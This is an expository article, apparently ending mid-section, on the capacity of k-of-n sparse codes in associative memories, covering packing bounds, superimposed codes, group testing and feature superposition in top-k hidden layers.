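# Storage capacity of k-of-n sparse codes in associative memories, and what it implies for top-k hidden layers

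## Sparse codes, associative memories and the meanings of capacity

An associative memory recalls a stored item when given part of that item or another item that was paired with it during storage. In neural network versions, an item is a pattern of activity over simple units, and the connections between the units store it. The best-known versions work best with sparse codes, in which each pattern switches on only a few units. Such a memory can hold more items than it has units, because the items share units and connections.

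Some present-day artificial neural networks contain a hidden layer that keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the active units form small sets much like the patterns of the classical memories. Whether the old capacity results imply that each unit of such a layer will serve many different features of the input depends a good deal on what "capacity" means, and the literature uses the word for at least four different quantities.

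### Units, patterns and k-of-n codes

A unit is one element of a pattern or layer. In the binary models, each unit is either on or off, so a pattern can be described as a set of active units or as a string of n ones and zeros. A k-of-n code contains only the patterns with exactly k of the n units on. The running example uses n = 1,024 and k = 10, so just under 1% of the layer is active in every pattern. The overlap of two patterns is the number of active units they share, which in this example ranges from zero to ten.

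Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, classifies codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. A local code has the lowest ratio, with one active unit per item (k = 1). His example is a computer keyboard without Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. In a dense code, such as the binary ASCII representation of the same characters, about half the units are active, which for 1,024 units means k near 512. Higher ratios need not be considered because, as Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding*, swapping on and off turns a code with 70% of its units active into one with 30% active without losing information. Sparse codes, including the running example, have a low activity ratio but more than one active unit.

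Foldiak and Endres also allow a local code to use several units for each item, as long as no two items share a unit. A code's sparseness therefore doesn't determine whether its units are shared. With one unit per item, 1,024 units can represent 1,024 items, but with ten unshared units per item, they can represent only 102. To represent more than 102 items, a 10-of-1,024 code must share some units between items, though its activity ratio stays the same.

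Unit reuse is the number of patterns to which a unit belongs. M patterns with k active units each have Mk memberships in total, shared among n units, so the average reuse is Mk/n. In the running example, this is about 98 patterns per unit at M = 10,000. The average doesn't depend on how the units came to be active or what, if anything, they represent.

### Recall from a part and recall of a partner

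Willshaw's Edinburgh thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), analyses one of the standard models and explains "associative" by analogy with classical conditioning. The memory receives a piece of information together with an address, and afterwards the address alone retrieves the information. The address is also a pattern, and is more commonly called the cue.

In hetero-association the cue and the stored item are different patterns, such as a face and a name. In auto-association they are the same pattern, and the cue is an incomplete or noisy copy of it. Willshaw's thesis describes auto-associative memories as content-addressable stores, in which an arbitrarily chosen part of the stored information acts as its own address. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, model both cases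 with one network. Connections run from a population of cue units to a population of output units, and making the two populations identical gives auto-association. In their illustration, each population has seven units and each pattern has four active ones. A cue containing only two of the four correct units retrieves the whole partner pattern.

*Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2017) describes recall in an auto-associative memory as a search for the stored pattern nearest to the cue. It distinguishes cues damaged by deletion, which only switches active units off, from cues damaged by noise, which also switches wrong units on. The search may return a stored pattern other than the nearest one, or a pattern that was never stored, and the probability of correct recall can fall to zero once the memory holds too many patterns. Any statement of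 capacity must therefore include how damaged the cue may be and how many errors are acceptable.

### Willshaw's local and distributed stores

Willshaw defines a store as local if each location contributes to the storage of only one message, and as distributed if a location may contribute to several. His example of a local store is an ordinary computer memory. He also applies the distinction to nervous tissue, where the locations are synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each synapse stores a single piece of information in a local theory of memory, but can store more than one in a distributed theory.

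Willshaw grants that a conventional local store, suitably organised, can reach the theoretical maximum of information per location, so he is not arguing that sharing creates extra room. In his view, local stores cope badly with a slightly inaccurate address, damage to some of the locations, or a request that uses an arbitrary part of the message as its address. Distributed stores should cope with these, but the record of one message may distort the record of another. He had to keep this distortion low enough for the store to remain efficient.

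A memory can hold more patterns than it has units without exceeding any limit on information, because it stores them in its connections. With a connection from every unit to every unit, 1,024 units have 1,048,576 connections. Knoblauch and colleagues note that, in models of this type, the maximum amount of stored information grows with the number of connections rather than the number of neurons. Comparing the number of patterns with the number of units, as people often do, is therefore misleading.

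Willshaw's definitions concern shared storage locations, which in these networks are connections, not units. Two patterns share a connection only if they have at least two units in common. Suppose that a memory records each pattern in the connections between its different units, and that one pattern consists of units 1, 2 and 3 and another of units 1, 4 and 5. The first pattern uses the connections 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and the second uses 1–4, 1–5 and 4–5. Both patterns include unit 1, but they share no connection, so the store is still local by Willshaw's criterion. If a third pattern on units 1, 2 and 6 is added, it shares the connection 1–2 with the first, and the store becomes distributed.

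### Top-k layers, features and what a unit stands for

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. They kept only the k highest activities in that layer to see what sparsity achieves by itself. On two standard image datasets, the method classified images better than several established alternatives, including denoising autoencoders and networks trained with dropout.

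*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) writes the same operation as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)).

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_pre from the input x and multiplies the result by a weight matrix, which gives one number for each hidden unit. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, which gives the code z. A decoder computes an approximation of x from z, and training reduces the squared error. If the k kept numbers are all nonzero, the active units form a k-of-n pattern. Their values are graded, though, while units in the classical memories are only on or off. A top-k layer also learns its patterns during training to reconstruct inputs, whereas the designer of an associative memory supplies the patterns and a simple rule stores each one in a single pass.

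A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, and we need this notion to ask what a hidden unit stands for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it surprisingly hard to define in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input is too broad, because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would then be a feature in its own right. Restricting features to concepts that people understand excludes properties that a network might discover first. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

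A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that monosemantic neurons were rare in large language models. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of language models (the blocks that process each position in a text separately) are as sparse a basis for features as the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find features. One should therefore check whether the units in a given layer are polysemantic instead of assuming it.

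In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping codes. In one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions when each feature is absent 90% of the time, and their directions form a pentagon. When the features are dense, the same model represents only the two most important.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that units can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each occupy their own unit and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the feature directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than dimensions, and rotating back restores the original code exactly. The paper therefore defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap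 and some single decoder can still recover every feature to a chosen accuracy.

A unit can belong to many patterns and still be monosemantic, and overlooking this is a more serious problem for the argument from capacity. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discusses several codes for coloured shapes, which he takes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In one, each unit stands for a colour or a shape, so "green square" activates the green unit and the square unit. The green unit is active for every green object and always means green. Olah calls this composition. Another code also reuses its units, but makes them polysemantic. It represents all the combinations of colour and shape with only four units, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. Olah regards this as maximal superposition.

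We therefore need to specify what a unit is reused for. A feature code is the set of w units that represents a feature. With F features, the average unit belongs to Fw/n feature codes. If each of 1,024 features has its own dedicated unit, this average is 1, even if combinations of the features produce many thousands of 10-of-1,024 patterns. Földiák draws a similar contrast between a code that assigns a random subset of units to each item and a code in which every unit represents a meaningful property. The two can be equally sparse, and both identify the item present, but only the meaningful code also shows in what respect two items are alike. Classical capacity analyses usually assume random patterns because independence makes the mathematics tractable, but Gritsenko and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic for real applications.

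### Four questions about capacity

| Question | Name | Unit of measurement | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patterns exist, and how many stay distinguishable? | Representational capacity | Patterns | n, k and the overlap at which two patterns become too similar |
| How many patterns can be on together? | Number of simultaneous items | Patterns at one moment | n, the size of each code, the number of possible codes and the method of reading them |
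| How many patterns can a set of connections store? | Pattern capacity | Patterns | n, k, the learning rule, the quality of the cue and the tolerated error |
| How much information does each connection hold? | Information capacity | Bits per connection | The number of patterns, the information in each and the information already in the cue |

Each question has its own formula, and a code that does well on one may do badly on another. In Földiák's comparison, dense codes have very high representational capacity but low memory capacity, and they can represent only one item at a time. Local codes can represent very few items, but any number of those can be active at once without confusion. Sparse codes have high representational and memory capacity, and can represent several items at once. The number of simultaneous items is limited because, when enough patterns are active together, their units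 happen to include all the units of some further pattern, which then appears to be present too. Földiák calls these false patterns ghosts.

Olah's note explains this tradeoff between the number of possible items and the number that can be present together. A set of n binary units has 2^n states. If features may occur in any combination, each combination needs its own state, so the units can represent only n features. If only one item is ever present, the number of items can grow exponentially with n. It is therefore wrong to quote the exponential number for a layer in which many features are active together.

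Pattern capacity and information capacity are more closely related. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) observes that, if recall is either perfect or hopeless, the two are proportional for any fixed fraction f of active units. The constant of proportionality is the information in one pattern,

−n f log₂ f − n(1 − f) log₂(1 − f) bits.

For n = 1,024, this comes to 1,024 bits when half the units are on and roughly 80 bits when ten are. A memory that holds a fixed amount of information could therefore store about thirteen times as many sparse patterns as dense ones, because each sparse pattern contains less information. With real learning rules, the total information stored differs between dense and sparse patterns, so the factor of thirteen is only an illustration, but it shows that storing more patterns does not necessarily mean storing more information.

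A simulation in Sommer and Palm's *Bidirectional Retrieval from Associative Memory* shows how far the counts can diverge. They stored 15,000 pairs of patterns between two layers of 2,000 units, with ten units active in every pattern. They therefore stored 7.5 times as many pairs as there are units in a layer, and each unit was active in 75 patterns on average. However, they measure information in bits per connection, with separate measures for hetero-association and auto-association. In auto-association the cue already contains part of the answer, so they count only the information the memory adds.

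Work on trained networks has added more meanings. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are called capacity or come up in discussions of it. Several concern how wide a layer must be for a given kind of decoder to recover the features that are present, which is close to the question of simultaneous items. Another is the number of new functions of its inputs that a network of a given size can compute, which has no real counterpart among the four earlier meanings. An associative memory only has to return what was stored in it, whereas a hidden layer has to supply later layers with something they can compute on.

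## How many k-of-n patterns exist and how many stay distinguishable

The first of the four capacities is a property of the code alone, before any network has to store it. To make a k-of-n pattern, we choose k units out of n. There are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) ways of choosing them one after another, and k! of these sequences lead to the same pattern, so the number of patterns is

C(n,k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!).

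With n = 1,024 and k = 10, this is about 3.3 × 10²³. The logarithm is easier to grasp. Each choice of one unit among 1,024 carries 10 bits, so ten choices carry 100 bits, and ignoring their order removes log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits. That leaves 78 bits, which is the information needed to single out one pattern. (The entropy formula in the previous section gives 81 bits at the same activity ratio because it lets the number of active units vary around ten.)

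By comparison, identifying one of 1,024 items takes only 10 bits when each item has its own unit, and identifying one of 102 disjoint groups of ten takes under 7. The number of patterns grows quickly once they can share units. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, calculate that two active units per pattern already give 523,776 patterns.

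A code that uses every pattern has no tolerance for error, because replacing one active unit with an inactive one turns one item's pattern into another's. Each 10-of-1,024 pattern has 10 × 1,014 = 10,140 neighbors that differ by one such swap. The number of usable patterns therefore depends on how much overlap we allow between them.

### The overlap of two random patterns

Fix one pattern and draw a second at random. For the two to share exactly b units, the second must take b of its units from the k active units of the first, and the other k − b from the n − k inactive ones. The probability is therefore

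P(b) = C(k,b) C(n − k, k − b) / C(n,k).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the overlap between two subsets of fixed size drawn at random from the same collection. Hanna et al. (2025) use it in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* to calculate how many connections two circuits in a language model would share by chance.

Each of the k active units in the first pattern is also active in the second with probability k/n, so the expected overlap is k²/n, or about 0.1 of a unit in the running example. The chance of no overlap is 90.6%, and the chance of exactly one shared unit is 9.0%. Two or more shared units occur in about one pair in 270, three or more in one in 12,800, and five or more in one in 149 million.

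Random sparse patterns are usually far apart for two reasons. First, two random patterns share on average only a fraction k/n of their active units, which is about 1% when 10 of 1,024 units are on, but would be half if 512 were on. Second, as long as the code remains sparse, a larger k makes a given proportional overlap much less likely, because more units have to coincide. Ahmad and Hawkins treat two patterns as matching if their overlap reaches a threshold, and compute how often random patterns match by accident. With 1,024 units and a threshold of half the active units, the probability of an accidental match is one in 14,587 for k = 4, one in 149 million for k = 10, and less than one in 10¹³ for k = 20.

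In a large collection, the closest pairs of patterns can overlap more than a typical pair does. Among the roughly 50 million pairs formed by 10,000 random patterns, we should expect about 185,000 to share at least two units and about 3,900 to share at least three. The expected number sharing five or more is only 0.33, so there is at least a two-in-three chance that no such pair exists. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) uses the same argument, adding up the probability of a collision over all pairs. For 1,000 units in blocks of eight, with one active unit per block, the argument gives about three billion random patterns before the chance of a significant overlap reaches one in 10,000.

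All of these figures are for patterns that are independent and equally likely. If similar inputs produce similar patterns, which is desirable in a trained layer, large overlaps will be more common.

### The packing bound

Suppose now that we choose the patterns deliberately and insist that any two of them share fewer than t units. Each pattern contains C(k,t) different groups of t units. No group can occur in two patterns, since those patterns would then share t units. There are only C(n,t) such groups altogether, so M patterns satisfy M × C(k,t) ≤ C(n,t), or

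M ≤ C(n,t) / C(k,t).

For t = 1, the patterns are disjoint and the bound is 102. For t = 2, two patterns may share at most one unit, and the bound is 523,776/45, or about 11,600. For t = 3, the bound is 178,433,024/120, or about 1.49 million. At t = 10, the patterns only have to be different, so the bound is C(n,k).

At t = 2 no two patterns share a connection, so a memory that stores each pattern in the connections between its units is still local in Willshaw's sense. In principle, it could hold eleven times as many patterns as it has units before any two patterns had to share a connection.

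Johnson's bound improves on this slightly by rounding down at each step. If any two patterns share at most one unit, the patterns containing a given unit have no other units in common. Each needs its own nine from the remaining 1,023 units, which leaves room for at most 113 patterns. Since this holds for every unit, the total is at most 1,024 × 113/10, or 11,571. *Improved Linear Programming Bounds on Sizes of Constant-Weight Codes* (Kang, Kim and Toan, 2011) states the general version, in which the bound for n units and k active ones follows from the bound for n − 1 and k − 1. For t = 3, this bound is 1,478,144.

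A collection that reaches the packing bound exactly is a Steiner system, in which every group of t units occurs in exactly one pattern. *Refined Absorption* (Postle, 2025) reviews what is known about when such systems exist. Rödl proved in 1985 that, for fixed k and t, some collections come as close to the bound as we like when n is large enough. In 2014 Keevash proved that exact Steiner systems exist for all sufficiently large n that meet certain divisibility conditions. The running example fails these conditions at t = 2, because each unit would have to belong to 1,023/9 patterns, which is not a whole number. Both results are proved only for sufficiently large n, so they don't tell us how close a code with 1,024 units can come to the bound, and we need an actual construction to find out.

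### Constant-weight codes and one active unit per block

Coding theorists call a set of k-of-n patterns a constant-weight code. They usually measure the distance between two patterns, which is the number of positions in which they differ. Two patterns that share b units differ in 2(k − b) positions, so limiting overlap is the same as setting a minimum distance. Graham and Sloane (1979) note in *On Constant Weight Codes and Harmonious Graphs* that set theorists had already been studying the largest number of patterns possible at a given minimum distance, as a packing problem. This maximum is hard to find exactly, even for very small codes. Kang and colleagues improved 23 of the known upper bounds for codes with at most 28 units.

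The overlap probabilities give a simple lower bound on how many patterns can be chosen so that any two share fewer than t units. We can build such a set by choosing any pattern, discarding every pattern that shares t or more units with it, and repeating with those that remain. Each choice removes at most the fraction of patterns that overlap a given one in t or more units, so the size of the set is at least one divided by that fraction. *Exponential decay of intersection volume* (2021) gives the general formula, which Levenshtein obtained in 1971. In the running example, it guarantees only about 270 patterns for t = 2 and 12,800 for t = 3, far below the packing bound.

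Graham and Sloane obtain their lower bounds by sorting all the patterns into classes. In the simplest case, the units are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and a pattern's class is the remainder when the sum of its active units' numbers is divided by 1,024. Exchanging one active unit for another changes the remainder, so two patterns that share nine units are never in the same class. At least one of the 1,024 classes must contain at least the average number of patterns, 3.26 × 10²⁰, though the proof doesn't show which one. The packing bound for this case is 3.29 × 10²⁰, so the result is within 1% of the best possible.

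Computing k − t such remainders instead of one, using sums of products of the units' labels in a finite number system, keeps the patterns further apart. This guarantees at least C(n,k)/qᵏ⁻ᵗ patterns, where q is a prime power no smaller than n. For n = 1,024, q can also be 1,024, since that is a power of two. For fixed k, this lower bound grows with n at the same order as Johnson's upper bound, but at n = 1,024 and t = 2 it guarantees less than one pattern.

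For small overlaps, a construction with one active unit per block does much better. It divides 1,010 of the 1,024 units into ten blocks of 101. Each pair of whole numbers a and b between 0 and 100 defines a pattern with ten active units, where the active unit in block x is the one whose number is the remainder of a + bx after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, two different lines a + bx agree in at most one block, so any two patterns share at most one active unit. This gives 101² = 10,201 patterns, which is 88% of Johnson's upper bound, and every unit in the blocks belongs to exactly 101 of them. Adding a term cx² gives 101³ = 1,030,301 patterns, any two of which share at most two active units.

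This is a small instance of a method that Kautz and Singleton devised for group testing, the problem of finding a few defective items by testing many items together. *Group testing schemes from codes and designs* (Barg and Mazumdar, 2015) describes the method as replacing each symbol of an ordinary code with a string that contains a single 1. Two patterns then overlap in exactly as many units as their codewords have matching symbols. *Improved Constants in the Kautz–Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing* (Tran and Scarlett, 2026) again uses Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords are lists of polynomial values.

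| Most units two patterns may share | Packing bound | Polynomial block code | Graham and Sloane's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 101 | less than 1 |
| 1 | 11,639 | 10,201 | less than 1 |
| 2 | 1,486,941 | 1,030,301 | 284 |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 3.29 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.26 × 10²⁰ |

Blocks are also a convenient format for a memory. *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* (Yao, Gripon and Rabbat, 2013) treats a message as a list of symbols, each of which selects one unit in its own block. With four blocks of 16 units, the message (9, 4, 3, 10) switches on the ninth unit of the first block, the fourth of the second, and so on. Allowing only one active unit per block reduces the number of possible patterns. If each symbol can be chosen independently, ten blocks of 101 units allow 101¹⁰, or 1.1 × 10²⁰, patterns. This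 is about one in 3,000 of all 10-of-1,024 patterns, but still gives over 66 bits per pattern.

### Why the count says nothing about storage

These numbers measure how many patterns can be told apart, not how many a memory with 1,024 units can store. For example, Ahmad and Hawkins find that a billion patterns with 21 of 1,024 units active can be told apart from a random pattern with an error probability below one in 10¹², even if a match requires only 14 shared units. But their calculation assumes that the billion patterns are stored in a list, and it compares the random pattern with every entry. The list takes about 144 bits per entry and grows with every pattern added.

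A network with a fixed set of connections can store patterns only in those connections. 1,024 units form 523,776 distinct pairs, so if each pair has a connection that is either on or off, the network can hold at most 523,776 bits. Specifying an arbitrary set of one million 10-of-1,024 patterns takes about 60 million bits, or about 114 bits per pair. A code with a million well-separated patterns exists, but no learning rule or recall method would let this network store arbitrary sets of that size.

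A regular code can need far less information. In the block code above, any two active units determine a and b, and simple arithmetic then gives the other eight. But the formula can produce only the patterns it defines. It doesn't record which of them have been stored, and it can't accommodate items that come with their own patterns.

Good separation doesn't ensure that an ordinary associative memory can use the code. Suppose we store all 10,201 straight-line patterns by switching on the connections between each pattern's active units. Any two units in different blocks lie on exactly one line, so every connection between blocks ends up on. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2018) counts a pattern as stored in a block memory if all the connections between its units are present. By this criterion, all 1.1 × 10²⁰ possible block patterns count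 as stored, and we can't tell from the connections which 10,201 we put in.

Storing 10,201 random block patterns would have been better. Some connections would have been used several times and others not at all, leaving about 37% of them off. A new random pattern looks stored only if all 45 of its connections are on, which has a probability of roughly one in a billion if we treat them as independent. Gripon and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large networks with l units in each of c blocks, a random new pattern almost always looks stored once the number of stored random patterns exceeds 2l² ln c by any fixed proportion. For ten blocks of 101 units, this formula gives about 47,000 patterns, well above 10,201. The code that was nearly optimal for keeping patterns apart is therefore a poor choice for this memory, because it never uses the same connection twice.

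Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, consider patterns with about ln n active units. The number of such patterns grows faster than any fixed power of n, but the number that pairwise connections can store grows only as n²/(ln n)². They show that connections joining groups of r units raise this capacity to the order of nʳ/(ln n)ʳ, though only in the sense that any given stored pattern remains stable when presented complete. However, the number of possible connections also grows as nʳ. With 1,024 units, moving from pairs to triples increases it from 523,776 to 178 million.

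## How many codes can be active at the same time

A hidden layer usually has to represent several features at once, not one at a time as in the previous section. Suppose each of F features has a code of w units, s features are present, and a unit is on if it belongs to at least one of their codes. We read a feature as present if all w of its units are on.

This rule never misses a present feature, because that feature's units stay on regardless of which other features are present. But it can also detect absent features, which are Földiák's ghosts. If two present features have the codes {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the rule will also detect a feature with the code {1, 4, 5}, even if it is absent.

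### The chance of a false detection

If the codes are random, a given unit lies outside one code with probability 1 − w/n, and outside all s codes with probability (1 − w/n)ˢ. Otherwise it is on. An absent feature seems present if this happens to all w of its units, which has a probability of

[1 − (1 − w/n)ˢ]ʷ.

For n = 1,024 and w = 10, the formula gives:

| Features present (s) | Units on | Chance that a given absent feature seems present | Expected false detections if F = 10,000 |
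|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 182 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 |
| 71 | 514 | 0.001 | 10 |

The formula overstates the risk because it treats the w units of a code as independent, although they must all be different. At s = 5, the exact figure is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The number of false detections depends far more on s, the number of features present, than on F, the number that could be present. On average there is less than one false detection as long as s is at most 51 for F = 10,000, 29 for F = 1 million and 13 for F = 1 billion.

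Ahmad and Hawkins derive the same formula, and use the term "union property" for the ability to store a set of patterns in one pattern. With 1,024 units and 20 patterns in the union, the chance of a false match is one in 680 if each pattern has 2 active units, but one in 5.5 billion if each has 20. If 18 of the 20 units are enough for a match, so that damaged patterns can still be recognized, the chance rises to one in 4 million.

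Larger codes reduce the risk only up to a point, because they also fill the layer faster. The risk is lowest when about half the units are on, which happens when w is about 0.69n/s. Ten units per code is therefore best for s = 71. For s = 20, using 35 units per code instead of ten would reduce the risk by a factor of a thousand, to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Bloom filters and superimposed codes

A Bloom filter uses the same principle to record which items belong to a set. As *Group Testing* (2019) explains, several hash functions assign each item to positions in an array of bits, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. An item is certainly not in the set if any of its bits is 0, and probably in the set if they are all 1. With 1,024 bits and ten hash functions, a Bloom filter can hold 71 items before the chance of a false positive reaches about one in a thousand. That is roughly 14 bits per item,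 however long the items are.

Superimposed codes are designed to rule out all false detections. *Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) credits Kautz and Singleton with introducing them in 1964, and one early application was searching punch cards. A code is a superimposed s-code if no union of s of its patterns contains all the units of another pattern.

The same condition arises in group testing, which began as a way to screen blood samples for syphilis. Each person corresponds to a feature, and each pooled sample to a unit. A person's code is the set of pools that contain their blood, and a pool tests positive if it contains blood from at least one infected person. With a superimposed s-code, a laboratory can identify up to s infected people from a single round of tests.

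Limiting the overlap between patterns is enough to produce such a code. In the block code of the previous section, 10,201 patterns have ten active units each, and any two share at most one. Nine patterns can therefore cover at most nine of the ten units in any other pattern, so nine features can be present at the same time without a false detection.

Ten active features can make an absent feature appear active if each of them covers a different one of its units. For ten features chosen at random, the chance of this happening to any absent feature in the code is about one in three billion. A limit that holds for every combination can therefore be much stricter than necessary for most of them.

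### Every combination or most combinations

According to *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices* (2015), a guarantee for every set of s features requires a number of units of at least the order of

s² log F / log s.

D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2014), in *Bounds on the rate of superimposed codes*, showed that this is also the right order. When s is large and F is much larger, the shortest possible code has between about 0.5 and 1.85 times s² log₂ F / log₂ s units. Their proof that such codes exist uses random patterns with a fixed number of active units, the k-of-n patterns of the earlier sections.

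If we only want success on most random sets, the requirement is much lower. Suppose w is chosen so that half the units are on. The chance of falsely detecting a given feature is then 2⁻ʷ, and the expected number of false detections is at most F × 2⁻ʷ. To keep this below a small number δ, we need w = log₂(F/δ), and the number of units is then

n = sw/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 s log₂(F/δ).

This grows in proportion to s, not s².

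At n = 1,024 the difference is moderate. Dividing the layer into 32 blocks of 32 units and using quadratic polynomials instead of straight lines gives 32,768 patterns, any two of which share at most two of their 32 units. This guarantees that every set of 15 features is read correctly. With the same number of random codes, each of 22 units, a random set of 32 features has less than a 1% chance of causing any false detection. No method could reliably identify more than about 105 features at once, because the possible sets would outnumber the states of the 1,024 units.

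The guarantee for every set allows far fewer simultaneous features once features have to share units. With 1,024 units and 1,024 features, each feature can have its own unit, and any number of them can be present. *Group Testing* cites a bound by Shangguan and Ge for the case where there are more features than units. It requires the number of units, n, to be at least about 0.864(s + 1)², where s is the number of simultaneous features. Adding a 1,025th feature therefore reduces the guaranteed number from 1,024 to at most 33.

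Better reading methods can't greatly reduce the number of units needed, at least for unions. Chen and Hwang proved that giving every set of s features a different union takes a number of units of the same order, even with unlimited computation to identify the set. A union records that a unit is on but not how many features switched it on, so some of the information can't be recovered.

The guarantee's value depends on how the sets of active features arise. *Group Testing* describes a suggestion by Gilbert and colleagues to imagine an adversary who knows the codes and chooses the most confusing set. Features in natural data aren't chosen that way, but they aren't independent either. If the codes of features that tend to occur together happen to cover another feature's code, a bad combination may be common. Accepting some mistakes also helps. In the comparison in *Boolean Compressed Sensing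 and Noisy Group Testing* (2009), partial reconstruction needs only on the order of s log F tests, even in the worst case.

### Real-valued codes

Units in trained networks have graded values, and features add up instead of forming a union. Suppose each feature has a direction, which is a list of n numbers scaled to length 1, and the layer's values are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, we multiply each of the layer's values by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and add up the results. A feature that is present contributes 1 to its own reading. Every other feature present contributes its overlap with that direction, an unwanted amount called interference, which may be positive or negative.

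The difference between the worst case and the typical case now comes from the signs of the overlaps. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an overlap of magnitude about 1/32. If s overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to about s/32, but if their signs are random, they largely cancel and the total is typically about √s/32. For 16 features, the interference is about 1/2 in the worst case, which makes present and absent features hard to tell apart, and about 1/8 in the typical case.

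In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out the worst case for any fixed linear readout. Their upper bound comes from choosing directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/s, which keeps the total interference below ε for every set of s features. Random directions have overlaps this small with about s² log F units.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the direction used to read a feature need not be the one that represents it. Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too small, the readout of at least one feature must overlap substantially, and with the same sign, with s other features. This requires on the order of

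(s² / log s) log(F/s)

units, nearly the same as for superimposed codes. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't change the order.

When codes are summed rather than combined by union, a better decoder can avoid the quadratic growth in the number of units. Basis pursuit looks for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that reproduce the layer's activity. With suitable directions, it recovers every set of s features from about s log(F/s) units. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, and a unit in the next layer can only compute a weighted sum and apply its activation function.

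No decoder can distinguish two sets of features that produce the same activity. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each feature is readable when it occurs alone, but if all three are present with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, as if none were present.

For the typical case, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes which s features are present and draws the directions at random. On the order of s log F units are then enough for the linear readout to succeed with high probability. Because interference can be negative, the readout can now miss present features as well as report absent ones. The two errors aren't quite symmetrical, because an absent feature receives interference from all s present features and a present one only from the other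 s − 1.

For n = 1,024 and F = 10,000, Vompa's bound guarantees a 99% chance of success with 8 features. A normal approximation to the interference, which closely matched Vompa's simulations when failures were rare, gives 11 features. A union of random 20-unit codes can hold 35, because a unit shared by several present features counts the same as a unit that belongs to only one.

### The ReLU model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues

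Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analysed a model very close to the one that Elhage and colleagues trained. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is a list of F zeros and ones that records which features are present. Multiplying it by W, whose columns are the F feature directions, gives the activity of the n units. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads every feature, the bias b lowers the readings, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The model succeeds if the outputs that remain above zero belong to exactly the features that are present. (In the paper's own notation, d is the number of units and n the number of features.)

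The best worst-case result is for equiangular tight frames. These are sets of equally long directions that are spread evenly through the space and in which every pair has the same overlap, apart from its sign. The three directions at 120 degrees are an example. No other set of F directions of length 1 in n dimensions has a smaller largest overlap. If F is greater than n + 1, such a frame allows exactly

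s = ⌊½⌈√(n(F − 1)/(F − n))⌉⌋

features to be present in any combination, where the brackets mean rounding down and up. When F is much larger than n, this is about √n/2.

One illustration uses 25 units and 50 features, for which every overlap is 1/7. With three features present, an absent feature has a reading of at most 3/7 and a present one has a reading of at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these limits always separates them. With four, both limits are 4/7, and some combinations fail. But the illustration combines six features, twice the guaranteed number, and the model still identifies them correctly.

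For 1,024 units and 10,000 features, the formula gives a limit of 17. This is only an estimate, because equiangular tight frames exist only for special values of n and F, and this pair isn't one of them.

Random Gaussian directions do slightly worse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that such directions can handle every combination of up to on the order of √(n/log F) features. The theorem's constants are too loose to be informative for the running example of n = 1,024 and F = 10,000, where it guarantees only one feature, while the upper limit is 108.

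In the random case, each feature is present independently with the same probability, and s is the expected number present. If the directions form a tight frame with small enough overlaps, the model succeeds with high probability for s up to the order of n/log F. The bias subtracts the average interference and half of a present feature's own contribution, so an error occurs only if the remaining interference exceeds one half. This is unlikely because the remaining interference is a sum of many small independent terms.

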